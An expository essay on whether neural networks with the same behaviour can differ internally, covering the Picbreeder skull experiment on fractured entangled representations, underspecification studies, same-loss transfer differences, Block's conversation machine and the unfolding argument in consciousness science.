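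The site evolved its networks with a version of NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very small networks. Mutations change the weights and occasionally add a unit or a connection, and each unit can have its own activation function, such as a sine, a sigmoid or the bell-shaped function 2e^(−z²) − 1. The bell-shaped function makes left-right symmetry easy to produce because it has the same value at x and −x, as does the distance from the centre. Any unit that receives only these two quantities and y produces a symmetric pattern, and so does any later unit whose inputs all come from such units. A weak connection from x can then make the two sides slightly different.

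### The skull experiment

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Stanley used the evolved skull as the known solution in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They first converted the evolved network, whose connections run irregularly from early units to much later ones, into an ordinary layered network without changing its computation. To do this, they sorted the units so that each came after the units it depends on, assigned them to layers, and added units that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection skipped a layer.

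They then kept the layered architecture, with its mixture of activation functions, and replaced all the weights with random ones. They trained this network by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels, using all 65,536 pixels in each of the 100,000 steps and mean squared error as the loss. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

This design ensures that an organised solution exists. The evolved network has the same architecture as the network trained by gradient descent, and its weights give zero loss because they produced the target. If training ends at different weights, the reason is not that the architecture cannot represent the organised solution.

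The two networks are very different inside. The evolved one has only 24 distinct patterns in its hidden layers, and its other units carry copies of them forward. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units produce the overall shape of the skull and features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has far more distinct patterns, many of them fine-grained patches that look nothing like a skull. Its patterns stay asymmetric through 12 layers, and only the output is symmetric.

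Kumar and colleagues also varied each weight in turn over a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. The picture remains a skull, and usually a symmetric one. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in no recognisable way and breaks its symmetry. The published figures show selected examples, but the full set is public, and they report that all the trained network's weights behave like the ones shown.

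They got similar results for the butterfly and the apple. The evolved apple has a weight that swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained apple, the weights that come closest to controlling size also change the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background's.

Before the conversion, Kumar and colleagues had tried to train the evolved network's original wiring by gradient descent from new random weights. All three attempts got stuck and never drew the skull. In the converted architecture, gradient descent did learn to draw the skull, but without the evolved network's organisation.

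These results don't conflict with the theorems showing that a function determines a network's weights, because the outputs of the two skull networks match only approximately, and only on a grid of pixels.

### Fracture and entanglement

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation (FER). "Fractured" means that the information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, as when separate computations draw the two halves of a symmetric face. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently, like the size and the stem of the apple, interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate. A UFR resembles a program that defines each function once and reuses it, instead of repeating slightly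 altered copies of the same code as an FER does.

A face with only one dimension is enough to show the difference. Let h(z) = ReLU(1 − 5|z|), a spike of height 1 that reaches zero at z = ±0.2, and put an eye at x = 0.5 and another at x = −0.5. Two ways to do this are

E(x) = h(|x| − 0.5)

F(x) = h(x − 0.5) + h(x + 0.5).

E and F are equal for every real x, but E contains the position of the eyes once and F contains it twice. Changing the 0.5 in E to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards and keeps the face symmetric. The same change to the first 0.5 in F moves only the right eye.

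Suppose we want the face to wink instead. In F, setting the output weight of one spike to zero closes one eye. No weight in E does this, because a single spike produces both eyes. So F is better factored if the eyes are separate concepts, while E is better unified if the concept is "a pair of eyes". The evolved skull is remarkable partly because it allows both kinds of change to some extent. But calling it organised means judging it by the changes a person would find natural. That standard is sensible for faces and butterflies, but much harder to apply to a task whose natural parts nobody knows.

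*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ under an intervention. This makes the definition more precise, but someone still has to decide which interventions count. Moving the eyes together would lead to a different conclusion about E and F than closing one eye.

### Would another basis reveal the order?

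The trained network might be better organised than it looks. It could encode a concept as a direction in the layer's activity that combines many units, rather than in a single unit. Drawing the units one by one would then obscure the concept, much as a 45-degree rotation made both hidden units of a linear network respond to both inputs.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They applied principal component analysis, which replaces the units of a layer with new combinations ordered by how much they vary. The trained network's patterns became slightly tidier but remained far less tidy than those of the evolved skull. They also repeated the sweeps in random directions, changing a whole column of a layer's weight matrix along a random vector, which is equivalent to changing a single weight in a randomly chosen basis. These sweeps still produced meaningful, symmetric variations in the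 evolved network and distortions in the trained one.

Testing random directions can easily miss a few meaningful ones among many that are not. In a column of 20 weights, the cosine between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 0.22, so a sweep would mix a meaningful change with many unrelated ones. The test does show that meaningful directions are rare in the trained network and common in the evolved one.

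Simple algebra shows that no change of basis can make every pattern in the trained network's layer symmetric. Any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so if the patterns in the new basis were all symmetric, the original patterns, which are weighted sums of them, would be too, and they are not. A new basis can only separate a symmetric part from the rest. In F, for example, the sum of the two spikes is symmetric and their difference is not, and the output uses only the sum. The trained skull could likewise contain an orderly part alongside a remainder that later layers cancel. It would then be less chaotic than the pictures suggest, but a change to one weight could stop the remainder from cancelling.

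### Does the mixture of activation functions matter?

The disorder might come from the unusual architecture, since few people train networks that mix sines, sigmoids and bell curves in one layer. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same three pictures. In the skull network, the hidden units show skull-like shapes overlaid with irregular fine patterns that cancel out by the output. The butterfly and apple networks are also disorganised.

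This answers the objection about activation functions but loses the best feature of the original design, because there is no evolved ReLU network that produces the skull to use for comparison. An organised ReLU network for the skull certainly exists, since small groups of ReLU units can approximate each of the evolved network's activation functions, but one may not exist at the size Kumar and colleagues trained.

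### What the breeders contributed

The evolved skull built on features inherited from earlier images, whereas the trained one was fitted by gradient descent to the final picture alone. In the evolved skull's line of ancestors, left-right symmetry arose by chance between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. People liked the symmetry, and all the descendants inherited it. A face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull.

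The two search methods being compared therefore had different information. The breeders' choices shaped the networks' internal organisation, somewhat like the intermediate labels that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added to their parity task. Kumar and colleagues use Picbreeder's networks to show that well-organised solutions exist and that a network can perform well without being well organised. They don't claim that Picbreeder's method is superior.

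Woolley and Stanley (2011) helped separate the effect of human breeders from that of the algorithm by running NEAT without breeders and making an existing Picbreeder picture its explicit target. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a fixed target can produce untidy networks under evolution too, since larger networks are not necessarily more disordered. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer project that rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents as the breeders. The same anatomical comparison on its networks would show how much their organisation depends on human taste.

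In 2018 Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Clune studied Picbreeder's networks systematically and found that separate control of features such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem was common. This suggests that the three pictures are not lucky exceptions among thousands.

The training method did little to favour a solution that used symmetry. Every pixel was a training example, so drawing the two halves separately could not cause errors on unseen inputs. The published settings also include no penalty on the weights, whereas the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some regularisation. The skull result shows what gradient descent does when the only objective is to match the target. It is weaker evidence about training with weight decay on a large and varied set of examples.

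### Changing the wiring and the depth

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether gradient descent would do better in a more suitable architecture. They took the layered version of an evolved network, kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode most of its wiring, and randomised the others. They then trained the network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. With suitable settings, many hidden patterns became symmetric, but this result was fragile and training never reached the evolved solution.

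This required the evolved wiring, which nobody has for most tasks. The second method finds a sparse wiring by removing redundant units from a trained network. It computes the cosine similarity between the activity patterns of every pair of units in a layer. When a unit and its closest match are similar enough, it deletes one of the two at random. Training then continues with the remaining weights, and the procedure repeats. This reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving patterns were more symmetric and easier to recognise.

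It isn't obvious why this works. The method merges units with overlapping patterns, but the two spikes in F don't overlap, so their similarity is zero and the method would keep both. Removing duplicates from a layer may force the remaining units to serve more of the picture, but that is a guess.

Before pruning, the network had 5,477 weights, which hold about 175,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. The picture has 65,536 pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 1.6 million bits at the usual eight bits per value. The network was therefore much too small to store the picture pixel by pixel and had to use some regularity in it. It evidently used the fact that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. The picture is also symmetric, but the network's limited size did not force it to use that symmetry in its hidden layers.

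Do and colleagues introduced a score for comparing networks. They add 0.5 to one nonzero weight, redraw the picture, and use a small Qwen3 vision-language model to check whether it still shows the same object. They repeat this for every nonzero weight, and the score is the proportion of these weights that pass.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
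| Similarity pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning with Muon, 20 iterations | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved in Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Muon is an optimiser that makes the changes to different units in a layer more nearly perpendicular, using a short iterative calculation at each step. Running 20 iterations of that calculation instead of five lowered the training loss and raised the score. The standard pruning methods scored zero even though they left about the same number of weights, so the score depends on which connections remain, not just on how many.

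I would not read much into the exact numbers. A weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test, so the score partly measures robustness, which a network can have without being well organised. The score also depends on the scale of the weights, since adding 0.5 barely changes a weight of 5 but completely changes a weight of 0.05. The paper is also inconsistent about the question put to the judge. In the main text, "Yes" means that the object has kept its identity, but the printed prompt asks whether there has been a meaningful change, which nearly reverses the meaning of "Yes". Still, Do and colleagues report that the ranking matches how the hidden patterns look, and the gap between the trained and evolved networks is large enough to be believable.

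The results were surprisingly sensitive to depth. The best depth for the skull was 12 layers, and with 11 or 13 the organisation disappeared. The butterfly and the apple had different best depths. More complex pictures, those that compress less well as PNG files, tended to need more layers. But Do and colleagues allow an error of six layers either way when predicting the best depth from the file size, so one would still have to try many depths. With that search, the method also gave partly organised networks for a car and a cat, which no one had bred on Picbreeder. Results were weaker for a scene with two objects and for a photograph of a butterfly against a background.

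Their theoretical explanation is that larger networks offer many more ways to scatter a computation than to keep it organised, so organised solutions make up a shrinking share of all the good ones. This is plausible, but the paper's mathematical results are inconsistent. For a task with three parts, the best architecture in theory has two hidden layers of six units. According to the text, almost every good solution there is organised, but the paper's table gives an upper limit of 0.26% for the organised share. A simulation supports part of the prediction. Networks learned to add three striped patterns, with ten random starts for each architecture, and organised solutions were most common with six units per layer.

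### Training a second network to judge the first

Sheppard and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original skull experiment, kept the architecture and changed the loss. They trained a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organiser (UFO), to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity. They trained the first network both to do its task and to produce hidden activity that the autoencoder could reconstruct well. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this should push the first network towards order.

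The autoencoder learns regularities from the hidden activity while the first network is training, so no one has to specify which ones to look for. The method relies on the observation by Nanda and colleagues that organised structure builds up gradually before a network groks. If a faint regularity is already present, the autoencoder can pick it up, and the additional loss then strengthens it.

Sheppard and colleagues trained two networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, one with the organiser and one without. The pictures were nearly identical, but the hidden patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much better in the network with the organiser. This is a judgement by eye, as in the original experiment.

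The numerical test was division modulo 97. The answer to x/y is the number z for which zy and x leave the same remainder after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. A small transformer with weight decay but no organiser fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps, but in one run it took about 79,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on examples it hadn't trained on. Adding the best version of the organiser cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, based on eight random starts for each method. Without weight decay, the organiser sped up grokking more than 100-fold.

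These factors cover only the transformer's training steps, not the training of the autoencoder, so the saving in computation is smaller. The 12-fold figure is also for the fastest of several versions. Even so, a speed-up this large is strong evidence that the organiser affects something that matters for generalisation, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of whether a pattern looks tidy.

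It is less clear that the organiser produces both halves of UFR. Kumar and colleagues warned that good organisation isn't the same as compression, because the most compressed description of one skull need not include a separate control for winking or opening the jaw. In the one-dimensional face, compression would favour E, which has a single spike. An organiser that rewards compressible activity may therefore reduce fracture more than it reduces entanglement.

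### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues attribute FER to what they call conventional SGD, which is gradient descent with a fixed architecture and a single fixed target. They say that gradient descent need not always produce FER and that other methods might also produce it, so "gradient descent learns bad representations" is a stronger claim than theirs.

The later experiments support the narrower claim. Sheppard and colleagues trained both butterflies with gradient descent, and the one with an additional loss was tidier. Do and colleagues obtained partial order with gradient descent by changing the wiring and the depth. NEAT also produced bloated networks when it was given a fixed target. In all the disorganised cases, the objective depended only on the output, so it did not reward organisation.

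Gradient descent is still part of the problem, though. Even with the evolved network's own wiring, which should have made the organised solution easiest to find, it got stuck or found a less orderly one. The best pruned networks in the table score less than half as high as the evolved ones. Nobody has yet shown that gradient descent can start from random weights and match the quality of the original skull.

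The order in which a network learns may explain part of the gap. The evolved skull acquired symmetry first and details later, so the details could build on the symmetry. A network that learns everything at once may need a regularity before it has learned it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a language model that sees arithmetic and calculus together. Calculus problems require some arithmetic, and if the model's general arithmetic isn't reliable yet, it may develop a separate version just for calculus. Merging the two later would require a reorganisation that the loss doesn't directly reward. This is a hypothesis about language models, and the skull experiment supports it only by analogy.

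More data might force such a merger. A network that had to draw thousands of different symmetric skulls could use much less of its capacity by encoding symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the organisation changes. Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, with an extra input that selected which one to draw, and found no organisation even after pruning. But the pictures were a skull, a butterfly and an apple, which have little in common, so this hardly tests whether many examples of the same kind would help.

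### Evidence from large models

Nobody can draw a language model's complete behaviour as a picture, so the evidence about language models comes from their answers to particular questions. Kumar and colleagues start with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. When they asked how many things someone has who owns three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms to add different kinds of object. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

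Their newer examples come from GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. The model could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times it tried to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These are all small tests on models that companies have since replaced.

Such failures are weak evidence of fracture. A model with one shared procedure for replacing items could still fail on sentences, because replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical and the model strongly tends to write grammatically. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as entanglement, and they may be right, but it could happen without two separate replacement procedures. Likewise, an ape's hand may be harder to draw because there are fewer pictures of it.

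They also argue that GPT-4's correct answers don't show that the fracture has gone, since the trained network's skull image is perfect too. They are right. But if errors count as evidence for FER and correct answers don't count against it, we can't tell from behaviour whether a model has FER, and have to look inside it.

Kumar and colleagues cite studies of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Its hidden activity encodes the state of the board, but it works out that state partly with narrow rules about particular squares, such as what to update when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. A player would use one rule for the whole board. Other studies found that language models do arithmetic with collections of rules that each cover a limited range of numbers. Both findings are much closer to what happened in the skull, where separate parts did the same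 job in different places.

Not every redundant or overlapping mechanism is a defect, however. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues runs the same calculation on five circles, and the repetition makes the right answer stand out more clearly. Some entanglement is also unavoidable. If a layer with d units encodes r features, each as a direction in the layer's activity, and r is larger than d, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Do and colleagues use a known result, the Welch bound, by which the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

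(r − d) / (d(r − 1)).

For 1,000 features in 100 units, this is about 0.009, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.095. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, however well the network is organised. The skull has so few features that its units can keep them apart. A language model probably has to encode far more features than a layer has units, so overlap in its hidden activity doesn't show that training missed a better solution.

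## Does internal organisation matter if behaviour is the same?

The disorganised skull network draws a good skull, so someone who only wants the picture has no reason to care how the hidden units produce it. For other purposes, the answer depends on what "the same behaviour" means, because people use the phrase for three claims of very different strength.

### Three senses of "the same behaviour"

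Two networks can give the same output on every possible input. Networks C and D, for example, both return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart while their weights stay fixed.

Networks may instead agree on every input in some domain. A and B agree on [−1, 1] but not below −1, and the binary and counting networks agree on all 1,024 bit strings but differ on some fractional inputs. These differences appear only for inputs outside the domain.

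The weakest claim is that the networks agree on the inputs somebody has tested. It is usually the only claim with direct evidence, since nobody can test every photograph or sentence. People often treat networks as equivalent on even weaker evidence, because they have the same score. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones.

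### Equal scores, different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.1 per day both for an illness with β = 0.6 and D = 2 and for one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But at the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the same time with the first illness, and about 30% with the second.

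To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images, by varying the last stage of its training. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover. Some used artificially corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. These are the average accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

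| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated images, two standard deviations either side of their average accuracy covered a range from about 15% to 25%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Misleading training images alone would not explain these differences, because all the copies should then have failed in the same way. Even on ordinary images, two copies disagreed 16% of the time on average, and on ObjectNet they disagreed 51% of the time.

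The results for medical images were more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more than sampling noise would plausibly explain on only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence after four comparisons.

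D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by pre-training it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The versions' accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. A stress test used sentences about people in various professions, worded so that the pronoun's gender doesn't change the right answer. The researchers measured how much the gender affected each version's answers for each profession, and compared this with the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in one version to 0.51 in another.

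These copies compute different functions that get the same score, and the stress tests don't show which internal differences make the functions differ.

### Equal loss, different transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a more tightly controlled test of whether language models with the same loss are equally useful for later tasks. They trained the models to fill in missing words in artificial languages, for which they could calculate the correct probability of every missing word and therefore the lowest possible loss.

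One experiment used sentences from a random grammar. The two later tasks were to identify grammatical categories at different places in a sentence's structure. For these tasks, the researchers kept each model's hidden layers fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the layers' activity. One model was trained normally. Another had an additional training objective designed to worsen its performance on the later tasks without raising the loss. A third, hypothetical model was a lookup table whose hidden representation contained only the correct probabilities.

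| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst results on both tasks. The original task requires only the correct probabilities, but the ordinary model's hidden layers also encode the sentence's structure in a form that a linear classifier can use.

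The spoiled model shows only that a bad hidden layer is possible, since the researchers made it bad on purpose. But they also found differences between models they had not spoiled. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better on later tasks, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the language. Accuracy on later tasks also kept rising during training after the loss had stopped falling.

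Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measure it by adding the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, so a smaller sum means a flatter solution. For squared error on [−1, 1], the sum is about 5.3 for network A and 13 for network B. On a third grammatical task, the sum was 8.0 for an ordinary model with 55.7% accuracy and 19.3 for a spoiled one with 50.2%. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the randomness in stochastic gradient descent slowly moves a network towards flatter solutions once the loss has reached its minimum.

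For a toy language of balanced brackets, flatness provably helps with a later task. One solution uses two ReLU units, with only one active at a time, to count how many more brackets of one kind there are than of the other. Another fits the same data with many random units, whose contributions partly cancel. The flattest solution avoids this cancellation, and its hidden layer also works for unbalanced strings, which never occur in the original training data.

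These results come from language models with at most 730 million parameters. Larger and more recent models can also reach the same score with different circuits. He and colleagues examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model that both recalled facts with 100% accuracy, and found that one needed two attention heads for this and the other needed three. This finding doesn't show how well either model would adapt to a new task.

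### When the weights change

Further training, editing and pruning all act on the weights, so they can separate networks that compute the same function on every possible input. For further training, we can calculate the effect if only the output weights learn. One step of gradient descent on an input x with target y changes the output for another input x′ by

2η(y − f(x)) × h(x)·h(x′),

where η is the learning rate and h(x) is the list of hidden activities for x. The dot product h(x)·h(x′) is an entry in the similarity matrix, which the function doesn't determine. In network C, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden representations, so a correction for one leaves the other alone. In the version of D with weights of 10 and −10, a correction for (1, 0) changes the output for (0, 1) ten times as much as it changes the output for (1, 0) itself.

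The weight sweeps in the two skull networks and the equivalent formulas E and F for a face showed that editing has similarly uneven effects.

Pruning affects the two parity networks differently. In the network that counts the ones, the last unit is active only when all ten bits are 1, so deleting it causes one wrong answer across the 1,024 possible inputs. In the network that chains nine gates together, the last unit corrects the sum when the parity so far and the final bit are both 1, so deleting it causes 256 wrong answers.

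Two networks can respond differently to pruning even if they use the same algorithm. If we multiply one unit's input weight in network A by ten and divide its output weight by ten, the algorithm doesn't change. But a pruning method that deletes the smallest nonzero weight would then remove that output weight, and the network would give 0 for every input on that unit's side of zero. Noise in the weights can also make equivalent networks behave differently, as it did with C and D.

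### The case for judging by behaviour

Users of a translation program need good translations and do not interact with its hidden units. All the evidence so far also consists of outputs on blurred photographs, on new tasks or after a change to the weights. Someone worried about blurred photographs can test the network on them, and someone who plans to retrain it can do so and test the result. On this view, internal organisation is at best an indirect sign of behaviour that users can measure directly.

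Broad training strengthens the case because it leaves fewer kinds of input untested. BiT beat ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table, and the gap was far larger than the typical difference between copies of the same network trained from different random seeds. Choosing the network with more training therefore helped much more than choosing the best random seed could have.

A network that looks disorganised may be the most accurate one available. Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks with the same overall map have the same test error, however they divide that map between their layers. Judgements of tidiness also partly reflect what people find natural. A hospital that rejected its most accurate classifier because the hidden units looked messy would harm its patients.

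This argument is right about a network that nobody will modify and that will receive only inputs like those in its tests. But it is hard to know that the inputs will be like that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, so broad training can cover many kinds of input but only a negligible share of possible inputs. Broad training also didn't remove the dependence on arbitrary choices in BiT. The accuracy of BiT's copies varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on ordinary images of the same kinds of object, while that of ResNet-50's copies varied twice as much.

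Direct testing also requires somebody to think of the right test. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, 100ReLU(x − 5), to network A. The new network computes |x| correctly for every input up to 5, but above 5 its output is too large by 100(x − 5). Tests on [−5, 5] would never reveal this, but anyone who read the weights of such a small network would notice it at once. Internal evidence can therefore suggest which inputs to test, though it is much harder to obtain in a network with billions of weights.

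### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers have asked whether internal organisation could matter even if two systems always produced the same outputs. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it matters for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason rather than being clever.

Block argued against a view of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first made the view as hard to refute as possible. Judges can be gullible, as Joseph Weizenbaum showed in the 1960s with a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and returning stock replies. Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody ever makes.

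The usual objections to behaviourism fail against this version. Perfect actors could pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour isn't sufficient for pain, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. People who are paralysed can't behave intelligently, but they still have the capacity for intelligent behaviour.

Block's counterexample is a machine with a list of every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's remarks are all sensible. People wrote the list in advance. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as sensible as a person's, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that the machine is not intelligent, and therefore that intelligence depends partly on the processing that produces the behaviour.

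Block thinks a system can be intelligent without processing information the way humans do. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. But he claims that some kinds of processing do rule out intelligence, and the list is his example.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if the person had just ten possible remarks at each of 80 turns, the list would need 10⁸⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is no objection to Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is, because a machine that could never be built can still be a counterexample to a definition. But it does limit what the argument shows about real machines. Any machine small enough to build would have to use regularities in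 such conversations to hold them, so it couldn't be Block's list.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that Block's machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes, and concludes that his argument fails. This objection has some merit, since a list of answers completed last year has no sensible answer to a question about this morning's news. Block could reply that the list might by luck contain the right answers. The dispute then depends on whether the capacity to respond sensibly includes responding to changes in the world, or only to the words on the screen.

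### The unfolding argument

Researchers have used the same kind of substitution in disputes over scientific theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that a system's consciousness depends on how its parts affect one another, and measures it with a quantity called φ. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness requires feedback from later to earlier stages of processing. On both theories, a feedforward network is never conscious.

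In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used the 1989 theorem against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. They argued that because feedforward and recurrent networks are both universal approximators, every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output function. Parity networks show how this works. A single exclusive-or gate can compute the parity of ten bits if we use it nine times, first on two of the bits and then each time on its last output and the next bit. Building a separate copy of the gate for each use gives a chain of nine gates with no feedback. The chain needs 18 hidden units instead of two and can't accept an eleventh bit, but every experiment has a limited length, so a long enough chain can match the recurrent network throughout it.

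Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
- Every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent, and the reverse.
- No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
- Brain activity can't serve as an independent sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what the theories have to explain.

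Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an equivalent feedforward implant. The person would still say they enjoyed the sound of rain and would give the same answers in every hearing test. If IIT's defenders accept that the person still hears consciously, their theory is false. If they deny it, they have no evidence apart from the theory itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or outside science.

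The substitution can also raise φ. One can insert a recurrent device with a high φ into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo its effect on the signal. The output stays the same, but φ can be as high as one likes. Doerig and colleagues argue that, with the right device, one could even build a system that reports seeing a cat while IIT implies that it is smelling ham. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the fact that the physical process such theories hold responsible for consciousness need not correlate with what a system does. Doerig and colleagues have since calculated φ for a small recurrent network and its feedforward counterpart.

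Some critics reject the fourth premise. They could argue that if φ matched people's reports in every experiment on human brains, we would have reason to trust it for systems whose reports we can't trust. Scientists often extend theories in this way to cases they haven't tested. But several theories might fit the human data equally well and disagree only about unfolded systems, whose reports this approach sets aside.

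Others appeal to first-person experience, from which IIT derives its axioms. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this appeal undermines the theory, because the axioms rest on reports of experience, and those reports would be no guide to experience if IIT were true.

### Can functionalism escape?

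Doerig and colleagues thought their argument did not affect functionalist theories, because these tie consciousness to what a system does. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. A feedforward network can do this by copying the information from layer to layer and letting other parts read it at any stage.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argued that the problem affects almost every theory. A test compares the experience a theory predicts from a system's internal data with the experience researchers infer from its reports. When two systems give the same reports, researchers must infer the same experience for both. If the theory makes incompatible predictions about the two systems, at least one prediction conflicts with that inference. If internal data and reports can vary independently,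 such a pair of systems exists for every possible report, and either the theory is false or every inference from reports is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel cite the 1989 theorem as one reason to think such pairs exist. A theory can avoid the conflict by making its predictions depend strictly on reports, but then no experiment could contradict it.

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replied that changing the internal data need not change the prediction. His example is a tollbooth counter with eight states, built once with feedback and once without. The same state has the binary code 100 in one version and 111 in the other, but it leads to the same next state in both. A theory that depends only on the abstract pattern of states and transitions makes the same prediction for both counters, so the substitution does not count against it.

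This works for the tollbooth, but two systems with the same behaviour don't always have the same pattern of states. A machine that reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd needs only two states. Another machine could give the same reports for every sequence using four states, by counting the ones modulo 4 and reporting whether the count is odd. If a functionalist treats the two patterns as different, Kleiner and Hoel's argument applies again. Merging equivalent states avoids the argument, but then all machines with the same reports reduce to the same smallest pattern, so the reports alone determine the prediction.

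Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, makes essentially this charge against Ganesh, calling the resulting theory trivial. But triviality may not be a fatal fault, since a theory that identifies consciousness with a pattern of behaviour could be true even if no experiment could test it.

### Substituting for a language model

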